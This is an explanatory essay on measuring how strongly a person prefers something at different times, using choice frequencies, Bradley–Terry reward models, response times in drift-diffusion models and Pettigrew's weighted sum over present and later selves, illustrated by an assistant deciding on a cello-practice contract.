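# Measuring how strongly a person prefers something, now and later, from choices, response times and willingness to pay

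## What a trade-off between present and later preferences requires

Preference strength, also called preference intensity, is how much more a person values one option than another, whereas preference order is only which option they prefer. Two people can both prefer tea to coffee while one barely cares and the other would cross town for tea. Strength matters when someone has to choose for people who disagree, because giving one person something they mildly want can deprive another of something they badly want. Economists and philosophers mostly discuss this problem for groups, but it also arises for one person over time. People's preferences change, often predictably, and a choice today can bind someone who will want something else by the time it takes effect.

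An AI assistant that keeps a person's calendar and signs contracts for her will face the problem in that second form. Suppose a user, Mara, is learning the cello and now wants her assistant to keep her evenings for music practice (option A). She expects that in a year, whatever happens in the meantime, she will want those evenings free (option B). A nearby music school rents practice rooms only on two-year, non-refundable contracts, and the assistant must accept or decline tonight. Mara's present self, meaning Mara with tonight's preferences, wants the contract. Her later self, meaning Mara with the preferences she will have in a year, will wish the assistant had declined. These terms imply nothing about personal identity. The later preferences are anticipated, meaning that she predicts them but does not yet have them.

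*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the question of which of a user's changing preferences an AI system should follow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that judging outcomes by the preferences people express during an interaction favors the earlier self. An assistant that considers only what Mara tells it tonight therefore favors her present preferences over her later ones, and one that considers only her later preferences has the opposite bias. To trade them off, an assistant needs to know how strongly she holds her preferences at each time.

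### What a reward model learns from comparisons

The standard way to train a language model on human preferences uses a reward model, which Nathan Lambert (2026) describes in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, and it turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the score. Nobody can write down a formula for a good response, so developers train the reward model on examples. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the reward model until it tends to give the preferred response the higher score. Then they train the assistant to produce responses that score well.

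The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other has a probability of about 73%, and one that scores 2 points higher has a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities.

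The data used in this procedure contain little information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Some early projects asked annotators to rate their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. But Lambert reports that the developers reduced each rating to a binary signal before training the reward model, so strong and slight preferences for the same response were recorded identically.

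Suppose the assistant fits such a model to Mara's choices, using one comparison from tonight (A over B) and one from a year later (B over A). The best-fitting score difference is zero, however strong or weak her preference is at either time. If the assistant uses three comparisons from tonight and one from later, the best fit gives A a 75% chance of being chosen over B, which is a score lead of about 1.1. The model now scores practice higher because the assistant asked more often in the first year. Repeated choices can show how strongly a person prefers something, but only under conditions that this pooling does not account for.

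### Why two rankings cannot settle a conflict

When a person's present and later selves disagree about two options, their rankings are opposite, so any rule that picks a winner from those rankings must favor one self in advance. Adding more options does not solve the problem. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) examines this possibility in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starting from the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow considered methods for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He set three conditions that look modest: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too; no single individual's ranking should prevail in every case; and the group's ordering of two options should depend only on how the individuals order those two. No method meets all three conditions.

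Pettigrew would drop the last one, because the position of other options gives a rough hint about how strong a preference is. Someone who ranks three things between A and B probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them side by side. The Borda count uses this hint by giving points for position. Suppose Mara has a third option, C, with half her evenings for practice and half free. Her present self ranks the options A, C, B and her later self ranks them B, A, C. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, A gets 5, B gets 4 and C gets 3. If the later self swaps its last two places, all three options tie on 4, even though neither self has changed how it ranks A against B.

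When the Borda count is used for voting, it gives people a reason to misreport their rankings. Pettigrew thinks this is mostly not a problem here, because the aim is to combine the selves' true rankings and no self submits a ballot. His more serious objection is that rank positions can be a badly wrong guide to strength of preference. One person may value being a police officer enormously and four other careers hardly at all, while another values all five enormously, with tiny gaps between them. The Borda count can give both people the same scores. The assistant can also make a preference look stronger by accident. If it lists six ways of splitting the week between practice and rest, A and B move further apart in both rankings and Mara appears to care more about the choice between them.

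### Utility and its scales

The rankings do not show how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Utility is a number that stands for how much a person values an outcome, and the utility difference u(A) − u(B) stands for the strength of the preference for A over B. Some theorists treat these numbers as only a compact summary of a person's choices. Pettigrew takes them to measure the intensity of a desire, which is psychologically real and has recognisable effects. On this view, stronger desires bring stronger hope, sharper disappointment and a greater readiness to take risks. The measurements discussed here need a view of roughly this kind, because a measurement can be wrong only if there is something real for it to measure.

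The numbers still depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose Mara's present self has utility 10 for practice every evening, 6 for the half-and-half week and 4 for free evenings. Doubling each number and adding one gives 21, 13 and 9, which represent the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Both sets rank the options in the same order, and in both the first gap is twice the second (4 against 2, then 8 against 4). But the ratio of practice to free evenings changes from 2.5 to about 2.3, so it is meaningless to say that she values practice two and a half times as much as free evenings.

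Rescaling of this sort, multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, doesn't change what one self prefers, but it can change which option has the higher total when two selves' utilities are added. Suppose Mara's present self has utility 10 for practice and 4 for free evenings, and her later self has 2 and 10. The totals are 12 for practice and 14 for free evenings, so the assistant should decline the contract. Now halve the later self's numbers to 1 and 5. Her later preferences and their relative strengths are the same as before, but the totals are now 11 and 9, so the assistant should sign.

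| Information | Example for Mara | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Her present self prefers A to B | Which option that self would pick |
| Ratios of differences within one self | For her present self, the gap between practice and a split week is twice the gap between a split week and free evenings | Trade-offs among that self's own wants |
| A unit shared between selves | One point tonight stands for as much strength as one point in a year | Whether the present preference for A is stronger than the later preference for B |

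The assistant cannot derive the last row from the first two, however precisely it measures each self separately. It also needs an exchange rate, the number of units of the present self's measured strength that count as equal to one unit of the later self's. Finding that rate requires further evidence or assumptions.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Given a shared scale, Pettigrew has a definite proposal for what to do with it. He treats a person as something like a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as its temporary chief executive. The utility of an outcome for the whole person is a weighted sum,

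U(outcome) = w₁u₁(outcome) + w₂u₂(outcome) + … + wₙuₙ(outcome),

where each u is one self's utility and the weights w are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Where outcomes are uncertain, the person multiplies each total by its probability and picks the option with the highest expected value. The probabilities are the present self's alone. Beliefs aim at the truth, and a rational present self has already taken account of what it knows about its other beliefs, whereas a later self whose *wants* the decision ignores has a legitimate complaint.

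Pettigrew argues for a weighted average, rather than the median or the product, on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from the members' views than it has to be. He measures the distance between sets of utilities in the ordinary geometric way and shows that, for any compromise other than a weighted average, some alternative is closer to every member's utilities. This gives the formula some support beyond convenience, though anyone who rejects his conditions on distance can resist the conclusion.

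His running example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She currently prefers conservation work, but she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police she will come to value conformity more and will like the work. Pettigrew supplies these numbers, all on one scale:

| | Aneri now | Aneri later, if she joins the police | Aneri later, if she takes the conservation job |
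|---|---|---|---|
| Police work | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Conservation work | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves and gives weight w to her present self and 1 − w to her later self. Each career's score is the weighted sum of its values to the selves who would exist if she chose it. Police work scores 3w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 7w, and conservation work scores 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5. Police work therefore scores higher if w is below 5/7, or about 0.71. This includes the case where she gives her present self twice the weight of her later one (w = 2/3).

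Halving the later police self's numbers gives police work utility 5 for her and conservation work 0.5. Her preferences are the same as before. But police work now totals 3w + 5(1 − w), or 5 − 2w, which is less than 5 for every positive w, so conservation wins if the present self counts at all. A change of unit that no observation of the later self's own preferences could detect has eliminated the range of weights, from 0 to 5/7, for which police work won.

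Aneri's case also needs a shared zero. Her choice decides which later self will exist, so adding a constant to the police officer's utilities raises the total for only one career. Mara expects the same later self whether or not the assistant signs, so a constant added to that self's utilities raises A and B equally and cancels out. Her case therefore needs only utility differences in a common unit. This would no longer hold if a year of nightly practice itself changed what she wants.

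The weighted sum also has a technical problem, which Pettigrew concedes. Its result can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In his example, a person is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie, and all of his selves value becoming her parent at 2 and not becoming her parent at 1, so the rule favors adoption. If he then splits the first outcome by whether Sophie turns out introverted or extroverted, and his later utilities shift along with his later beliefs about her, the same rule with equal weights gives adoption a value of 0. Pettigrew's answer is to describe outcomes finely enough to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about. That standard is demanding for Mara's assistant, because "free evenings" may be too coarse a description if her later self cares mainly about whom she spends them with.

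### Strength is a measurement, weight is a choice

The weight in these sums is how much a self's preferences ought to count once the strengths are on one scale. We can't learn it from data about Mara, however much we collect. Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on weights, and he thinks the ones he accepts look more like moral constraints. He suggests giving more weight to selves that share more memories, beliefs and values with the present self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the Cardiff University blog Open for Debate, he says that a person owes her future selves some weight and may favour her present self a little, but he doesn't specify how much in either case.

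Susanne Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) illustrates this gap with two cases. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that once retired he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Fernanda has the same two preferences in the opposite order. Weighting by psychological closeness favours the present self in both cases, so Fernando gives to charity and Fernanda gets her portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably reply that Fernanda's later values deserve more weight because they are morally better. That dispute would remain even if Fernando's and Fernanda's preferences were equally strong. Burri concludes that the formula offers limited practical guidance, which seems right, though it does show where the disagreement lies.

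Strength and weight are harder to separate in practice than in theory because they are multiplied together in the sum. Halving the later Mara's preference strengths while keeping the weights equal leads to the same decision as leaving the strengths unchanged and giving her present self two thirds of the weight. An assistant with a badly calibrated strength scale would therefore favour one self without anyone having decided that it should.

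### Measuring strength without gambles

The classical way to measure utility uses gambles. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed assigning numbers to a person's best and worst outcomes, then finding the gamble between those two that she considers exactly as good as any given outcome in between. If Mara's present self has the utilities above, she should be indifferent between the half-and-half week for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of full practice and a two-in-three chance of free evenings, because 6 is a third of the way from 4 to 10.

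Her answer also depends on how she feels about risk. Pettigrew, who uses the method, grants that it can fail when someone values an outcome highly but still won't take much of a risk to get it. A cautious Mara might accept the gamble only at an even chance of full practice, and the method would then put the split week at 7 instead of 6. If she grew more cautious over the year, the method would show a change in the strength of her preferences when only her caution had changed, which is a flaw in a method meant to compare the two dates. Lambert adds that the assumptions behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are open to challenge for human feedback, where even the way an interface displays the options influences what people prefer. Also, few people want their calendar software to ask them to consider gambles over how they spend their evenings.

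Three other kinds of evidence require no gambles: how often Mara chooses one option over the other, how quickly she chooses it, and how much she would pay to get it.

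## Estimating preference strength from how often an option is chosen

People who face the same choice repeatedly don't always choose the same way, and they waver more when they value the options about equally. Suppose the assistant offers Mara a practice session or a free evening on forty Tuesdays, and she picks practice on thirty of them. If she cared more about the cello, she would presumably pick practice more often. A random-utility model specifies this relation mathematically, so the assistant can use it to estimate how strongly she prefers practice from how often she chooses it.

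### From noisy choices to the Bradley–Terry model

In a random-utility model each option has a fixed utility, and on each occasion some random noise, ε, raises or lowers it. The person picks whichever option has the higher total. So Mara picks A over B when

u(A) + ε_A > u(B) + ε_B,

which is the same as saying that ε_B − ε_A is smaller than u(A) − u(B). If F(x) stands for the probability that this noise difference falls below x, then

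P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)).

That much holds for any kind of noise. The Bradley–Terry model follows from one particular F, the logistic curve:

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/s)).

Here s is the noise scale, the size of the random part of choice. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the noise difference has this shape if the noise on each option is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for every option. Solving for the utility difference gives

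ln[P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = (u(A) − u(B)) / s.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. With s set to 1, this is the earlier formula rearranged, so shares of 73% and 88% correspond to log-odds of about 1 and 2, and a share of 95% to about 2.9. Equal increases in strength therefore produce smaller and smaller increases in the share.

A reward model reaches the same numbers by a different route. For each recorded choice, training computes a loss,

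loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

and adjusts the scores to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen option leads by 1, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Now suppose the data contain many choices between the same A and B, with A winning a fraction p of them. Writing Δ for A's lead in score, the slope of the average loss is σ(Δ) − p. It reaches zero when σ(Δ) = p, so the best-fitting lead is exactly the log-odds.

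The formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. Sun and colleagues describe the usual reading in reward learning, in which each annotator has a fixed personal bias and would always give the same answer, so answers vary only because annotators differ. On that reading, 73% measures agreement among annotators, and a question that divides them evenly into two groups with strong opposing preferences would give the same percentage as one that nobody cares about.

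For a single person, the variation has to come from differences between occasions, and theorists disagree about what varies. In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) explain that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes placed the randomness in the act of choosing, while others place it in the psychological causes of choice, including preferences themselves. If Mara's preferences fluctuate, she might desperately want to practise on 73% of evenings and desperately want to rest on the others. Her log-odds of practising would be 1, the same as for someone with a mild, steady preference for practising who sometimes picks carelessly.

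### The noise scale is the unit

Both of those people have a utility difference of one noise scale, but Mara's noise scale is much larger. Choice frequencies measure preference strength only relative to the noise scale. Doubling the noise scale halves every log-odds, even if the person cares as much as before.

Suppose Mara's utility difference is 2 in favor of practice and her noise scale is 1. She picks practice 88% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2. A year later she prefers free evenings just as strongly, but she answers the assistant's questions on her phone between meetings, and her noise scale is 2. She picks the free evening 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1. An assistant that read log-odds as strength would conclude that her later preference was half as strong. More choices between the same two options wouldn't correct the mistake, because the probabilities depend only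 on the utility difference divided by the noise scale.

Sun and colleagues remark that the noise constants can be absorbed into the utilities. This is harmless for ranking responses, and for comparing preferences at one date if the noise is the same for every pair of options. For example, if practice against a split week gives log-odds of 2 and a split week against free evenings gives 1, the first gap is twice the second whatever the value of s. The value of s then matters only when the assistant compares tonight's log-odds with next year's.

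### The consistency that frequencies need

The idea predates both reward models and the 1952 Bradley–Terry model. Nineteenth-century psychologists built scales of sensation by counting how often people could tell two stimuli apart. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone gave the approach its random-utility form, with normally distributed noise. Luce's 1959 version made the probability of choosing an option proportional to its value v, so that P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with v = e^(u/s).

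Most economists of the time thought that choices could reveal only an ordering. Baccelli and Mongin quote the economist R. G. D. Allen, who wrote in 1935 that claims about the intensity of preference could rest only on introspection or on questioning people. Gérard Debreu challenged this in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), as did Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, a report that became a book chapter the following year. They defined a utility function as any set of numbers for which

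P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d),

where P(a,b) is the probability of choosing a over b. The definition doesn't mention the shape of the noise. It requires only that a larger difference in utility goes with a larger choice probability.

Such numbers exist only if the frequencies satisfy what Davidson and Marschak call the quadruple condition: if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d). For example, if the options are weeks with different numbers of practice evenings, and Mara picks five evenings over four at least as often as she picks one over none, then she must pick five over one at least as often as four over none. Both spans contain the stretch from four evenings to one. The span from five to one adds the step from five to four, while the span from four to none adds the step from one to none, and by assumption the step from five to four is at least as large.

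For three options, the condition implies that if Mara picks practice over a split week 70% of the time and a split week over free evenings 80% of the time, she must pick practice over free evenings at least 80% of the time. If she does so only 75% of the time, no set of utilities fits her choices in the required way.

Some plausible choices would break this rule. Suppose Mara picks a practice session over a film 60% of the time. Offered the same practice session with or without a free coffee, she takes the coffee 99% of the time because the comparison is so easy. The rule then requires her to pick practice with coffee over the film at least 99% of the time, but a coffee is unlikely to make that much difference. The noise in her choices depends on how easy the two options are to compare, so frequencies from the two pairs don't measure preference strength in the same unit.

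Davidson and Marschak prove that if this condition holds and the set of options is rich enough (roughly, intermediate options are always available), a utility function exists and is unique except for its zero and unit. Debreu proved a similar theorem under a different richness assumption. Choice frequencies can therefore determine the ratios of utility differences without any assumption about the noise distribution. The assistant would look for weeks between A and B that make each choice between neighbours equally hard, then count the steps.

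### How much the noise distribution matters

In practice an assistant has only a few options and choice frequencies, so it makes up for the missing data by assuming a distribution for the noise in choices. This is usually either logistic, as in the Bradley–Terry model, or normal, as in Thurstone's. Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic version's popularity to its mathematical convenience and better fit to data, citing work on rating players in games.

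For moderate preferences, logistic and normal noise give almost the same predictions. With the earlier 70% and 80% shares for neighboring options, logistic noise predicts that Mara will pick practice over free evenings 90% of the time, and normal noise predicts 91%. It would take thousands of choices to tell them apart.

Logistic and normal noise give noticeably different strength ratios when a preference is nearly certain. Under logistic noise, a 99% preference has a strength of 4.6 and a 75% preference has a strength of 1.1, a ratio of 4.2. Under normal noise, the strengths are 2.326 and 0.6745 in that model's own unit, a ratio of 3.4. Suppose that Mara's present self picks practice 99% of the time, her later self will pick free evenings 75% of the time, the noise scale is the same at both dates, and the later self gets four times the weight. Whether she should take the contract then depends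 on the curve, though nobody chose the logistic curve with that decision in mind. The contract comes out ahead under logistic noise because 4.2 is more than 4, and declining it comes out ahead under normal noise because 3.4 is less than 4.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, offer evidence against the logistic curve. They asked people what they would pay for the better of two chatbot answers, and the amounts were more concentrated around the middle, with thinner tails, than in a logistic distribution. This comparison needs care, because the distribution of amounts mostly reflects how utility differences vary across thousands of pairs. The Bradley–Terry model assumes logistic noise around the utility difference for each pair and makes no assumption about how those differences vary across pairs.

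### Preferences that are almost never reversed

Choice frequencies also make it hard to tell near-certain preferences apart, because reversals are rare. Someone who picks A 99% of the time has a 37% chance of picking it in every one of 100 choices, and someone who picks it 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. Both may well produce the same record, even though the second preference is 50% stronger when measured in log-odds (6.9 versus 4.6).

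If Mara always chooses A, the strength of her preference has no finite best estimate, because the training loss keeps falling as A's estimated lead grows. Her choices still give a lower bound. After 100 choices for A, the assistant can be 95% confident that her reversal rate is below about 3%, which puts her log-odds of choosing A above about 3.5, though the true figure could be 4 or 40. Slips make strong preferences even harder to measure, because if she taps the wrong button once in a hundred times, her log-odds can't rise much above 4.6 however strongly she prefers A.

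A person who always takes 6 cents over 5 cents will also always take $5,000 over nothing. By Davidson and Marschak's definition, the two differences in utility would then be equal, which they call "intuitively absurd". Their theory therefore excludes any pair in which one option is always chosen.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example for language models. In one pair of answers, the only difference is an obvious spelling error. In another, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements about the same importance. At these rates, most choices of the worse answer are probably slips, which don't depend on the stakes. So even if people chose the worse answer less often in the medical pair, the difference would probably be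 a poor measure of how much more that improvement matters.

Intermediate options can sometimes help measure a strong preference. If Mara picks one practice evening over none, two over one, and so on up to five, each 75% of the time, then each step is worth 1.1 in log-odds, and her preference for five evenings over none is about 5.5. She would pick five over none 99.6% of the time, too often for a direct count to be useful. But this method only works if choices between neighboring options are as noisy as the choice between five evenings and none, and the free coffee example suggests that small steps along a single dimension can be unusually easy to choose between. There may also be no series of intermediate answers between good medical advice and dangerous advice.

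### When each pair appears only once

The data used to train reward models rarely include choice frequencies that could be converted into preference strengths, because a dataset of N responses typically has N/2 comparisons, with each response appearing only once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot ranking, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. For a single recorded choice, the loss always falls as the winner's lead grows, so fitting that choice alone would push the lead towards infinity.

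The lead stays limited because the same model also has to score every other response. A reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so responses with similar features get similar scores. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank*, standard training then depends entirely on generalization between comparisons to learn how strong a preference is.

Suppose the assistant has records of 100 evenings, and Mara chose cello practice on 73 of them. If the model's only feature is whether an evening involves practice, it treats the records as 100 repeats of the same choice and gives practice a lead of 1. If we add a feature for whether her friends were meeting that night, and they met on exactly the 27 evenings when she didn't practice, the model can fit every choice perfectly by giving practice an enormous lead on ordinary evenings and her friends an enormous lead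 on the others. The estimated strength of her preference therefore depends on which evenings the model treats as alike.

Sun and colleagues give a theoretical reason to trust this process. They prove that a suitable neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, if the true rewards vary smoothly with the features. But a small error in probability can mean a large error in strength. If the true probability is 99%, a prediction of 99.9% is off by less than one percentage point but overstates the log-odds by about 2.3.

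Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model needs only to get the order right, because any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same best response. This holds when an assistant chooses among responses to one prompt, but training involves trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. They also prove that no procedure given only the winner of each comparison can find the most preferred model in every case. For Mara's assistant, the order would not be enough anyway, because her two selves rank the options in opposite orders.

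Kaufmann and colleagues propose a way to check whether a model has learned how far apart options are in utility, as well as their order. Their Pearson distance correlation compares the sizes of the true and predicted utility differences over random pairs, ignoring which option has the higher utility. A score of 1 means the sizes match up to a change of unit, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about them. Calculating it exactly requires the true utilities, which researchers have in simulations but almost never for people. Another approach is to train on direct judgements of which of two preferences is stronger, as Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) do in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*.

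### Whether people vary their choices on purpose

If Mara varied her choices deliberately, their frequency would reflect the mixture she wanted, and converting it to log-odds would be a mistake. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found evidence that people do this. Their participants chose between monetary lotteries, knowing that only one randomly selected decision would count for payment. When the experimenters asked a question three times, far apart and without warning, 90% of participants changed their answer at least once. When they then asked questions three times in a row and announced the repetition beforehand, 71% still varied their answers. When participants could pay a small fee to let a coin decide, 29% did so at least once.

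In a questionnaire afterwards, most of the people who had varied their back-to-back answers said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. People also varied their answers in choices that didn't involve lotteries. In short follow-up experiments, 34% of participants did so on questions about money at different dates, and 42% did so on questions about dividing money between people.

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomization was the main reason people changed their answers in their data. This conclusion rests on their stated assumption that noise stays the same when a question is repeated immediately. If the noise changes each time, a random-utility model can also explain the changing answers. They also reported that differences in expected utility did little to predict who varied their answers and when, which would count against using choice frequency to measure preference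 strength.

*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) disputes that last finding. Agranov and Ortoleva had sorted their questions into hard and easy, and nearly all the variation occurred in the hard ones. But the lotteries in each hard pair differed in expected value by at most $7.25, while those in each easy pair differed by at least $15. "Hard" therefore meant nearly the same as "having a small difference in value", so including it in the statistical analysis left little variation for the utility difference to explain.

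In a new experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 103 participants choose between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs four times, with the repetitions spread out. They estimated each person's utilities from 20 other pairs. Participants made the same choice all four times in 81% of cases, and they were less consistent when their estimated utilities for the two lotteries were closer together. Estimating preference strength from choice frequency depends on this relation. But the utilities came from a random-utility model, so the result shows that choices in one set of pairs predict consistency in another. The experiment had no independent measure of how much participants cared.

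The same participants later chose a mixture explicitly, by picking an urn whose four balls determined which lottery they would get. Each available mixture corresponded to a possible split of their four earlier choices between the two lotteries. In the 945 cases where someone chose an urn containing both lotteries, the mixture matched their earlier choices only 15% of the time. Someone who made each earlier choice at random, in the proportions of that mixture, would have matched it about 40% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the low match rate. Most of those who chose three balls for the lottery with the higher expected value and one for the other had earlier picked the higher-value lottery all four times.

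These results make deliberate mixing an unlikely explanation for most inconsistency when repetitions are spread out and unannounced. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues still accept that some people want to mix when the opportunity is obvious. The dispute is still open. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the Agranov and Ortoleva design and found that variation in choices was related to conflicts between salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, and that task difficulty could not explain it.

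Adding options would be a further test. In ordinary random-utility models, an extra option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) shows that deliberate randomization must sometimes break this rule, because an option can become more attractive when there is another to mix it with.

Mara has a much more ordinary reason to mix practice and rest in her calendar. Only one choice counted in the experiments, but she lives through all of her evenings. If she practises on three evenings out of five, the formula gives log-odds of 0.4, a weak preference for practice. But she may feel strongly that a week should have three evenings of practice and two of rest. The assistant could avoid this error by asking her to choose between whole weeks.

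### What the method needs from Mara

Counting choices has the strongest support where researchers can check the answer. When people judge which of two lines is longer or which of two lights is brighter, they make more errors as the real difference shrinks, a pattern that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace through more than a century of experiments. Preferences seem to behave similarly. Counting also uses decisions that people make anyway, and the assistant can use the quadruple condition to detect when its numbers are meaningless. Counting is a reasonable measure of relative preference strength at one date for small, frequent choices between options that Mara finds fairly close.

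The choices have to be separate decisions, though, and memory can prevent that. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak repeatedly offered people the same pairs of wagers. The wagers were equally valuable on average, so the researchers expected people to waver, but participants almost always repeated their earlier answer. Reversing the order and inserting other questions made no difference. Participants' remarks suggested that they remembered what they had said. In the main experiment, each of 17 students made 319 choices and never saw the same pair twice, and the researchers tested the theory on sets of related wagers. An assistant that keeps asking Mara the same question may likewise mistake her memory of earlier answers for a very strong preference.

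Spacing the questions out reduces this problem but takes time. Her thirty practice sessions in forty Tuesdays give log-odds of 1.1, with a 95% range from about 0.4 to 1.8, assuming nothing else about her changed in between. Forty Tuesdays take nine months, most of the year over which she expects her preference to reverse.

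## Estimating preference strength from choices and response times together

Even after forty Tuesdays, the estimate is as vague as "between 0.4 and 1.8". The assistant can learn more from each choice if it also records how long Mara takes to make it. People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they find the two about equally good. So even if Mara picks practice every time, her response times can help show how strongly she prefers it. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain choices and response times together, gives a numerical estimate of that strength.

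### How the drift-diffusion model works

The model treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. When Mara chooses between practice (A) and a free evening (B), the model assumes that four things happen:

1. She reads the question. This takes a fixed time, the non-decision time, during which she hasn't started comparing the options.
2. She compares the options, and evidence accumulates from zero. After τ seconds of comparing, the evidence stands at mτ plus random noise with variance τ. The drift, m, is the average speed at which evidence accumulates, and the model sets it equal to the utility difference u(A) − u(B).
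3. She stops as soon as the evidence reaches one of two barriers, at a and −a. She chooses A at the upper barrier and B at the lower one. The more cautious she is, the larger a is.
4. Her response time is the reading time plus the decision time, which is the time she spent comparing.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, start from two standard formulas for this model:

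P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2am))

mean decision time = (a/m) × tanh(am)

Here tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)), which is close to x when x is small and close to 1 when x is large. If the drift is zero, the mean decision time is a².

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with log-odds of 2am. So the noise scale is 1/(2a), and more caution makes choices less noisy. With a drift of 1 and a barrier of 1, Mara picks practice 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. If she becomes twice as cautious, with a barrier of 2, she picks it 98% of the time and takes 1.93 seconds. Her log-odds double from 2 to 4, even though her preference is no stronger.

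The two formulas have a useful consequence. Code each choice c as +1 for A and −1 for B, so that the mean choice is tanh(am). Dividing by the mean decision time gives

mean choice / mean decision time = m/a.

When Mara stops, the evidence is at either a or −a, so on average it is a times the mean choice. The noise averages out to zero, so the average evidence is also m times the mean decision time. Setting the two equal shows that m/a is the mean choice divided by the mean decision time.

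More caution means a higher barrier, which raises the log-odds, 2am, and lowers the ratio, m/a. Multiplying the two gives 2m², and dividing the first by the second gives 2a². For the cautious Mara, the log-odds are 4 and the ratio is 0.5, so m is 1 and a is 2. Choices and response times together can therefore separate how much she cares from how careful she is, which choices alone can't do. Both values are still in units of the noise in her evidence, which the model assumes has a fixed size.

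### Why times help most with strong preferences

Suppose the barrier is 1 and Mara's drift towards practice is either 3 or 5. She would choose a free evening over practice about once in 400 choices in the first case and once in 22,000 in the second, so the assistant would need well over a thousand choices to tell the two cases apart. But her mean decision times would be 0.33 and 0.20 seconds. With twenty timed decisions in each case, the two averages would typically differ by nearly three standard errors.

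Fisher information makes the comparison general. If each observation carries information I about the drift, n observations give an estimate with a standard error of roughly 1/√(nI). A choice alone carries information a²(1 − tanh²(am)). If the barrier is known, a choice together with its decision time carries information equal to the mean decision time.

| Drift (barrier 1) | Share choosing A | Information from the choice alone | Information from the choice and its time |
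|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.0099 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.00018 | 0.20 |

At a drift of 0.5, one timed choice gives about as much information as 1.2 untimed ones. At a drift of 3 it gives as much as about 34, and at a drift of 5 as much as about 1,100. When the options are close, Mara's choices already vary enough to show how close they are, so the response times add little. When one option is clearly better, her choices stop varying, but her response times keep getting shorter as her preference gets stronger.

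Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop that asks users whether to buy or skip each recommended product. The skip rate is close to 100% for most products, but users are quicker to skip the ones they really dislike. The shop could instead ask only about close calls, where choices are informative, but these take longer to answer, and the shop doesn't know in advance which products they are.

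### Fitting the ratio across many pairs

Li and colleagues use the ratio to estimate a person's utility for many options at once. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as hours of practice and hours spent with friends. For each pair of options, they add up the choices, coded +1 and −1, and divide by the total decision time. If Mara picks A over B nine times out of ten and takes 8 seconds in all, the ratio is (9 − 1)/8, or 1 per second. Ordinary linear regression of these ratios on the differences in features then gives the feature weights, each divided by the barrier. Logistic regression, the usual method for choices alone, gives the weights multiplied by 2a.

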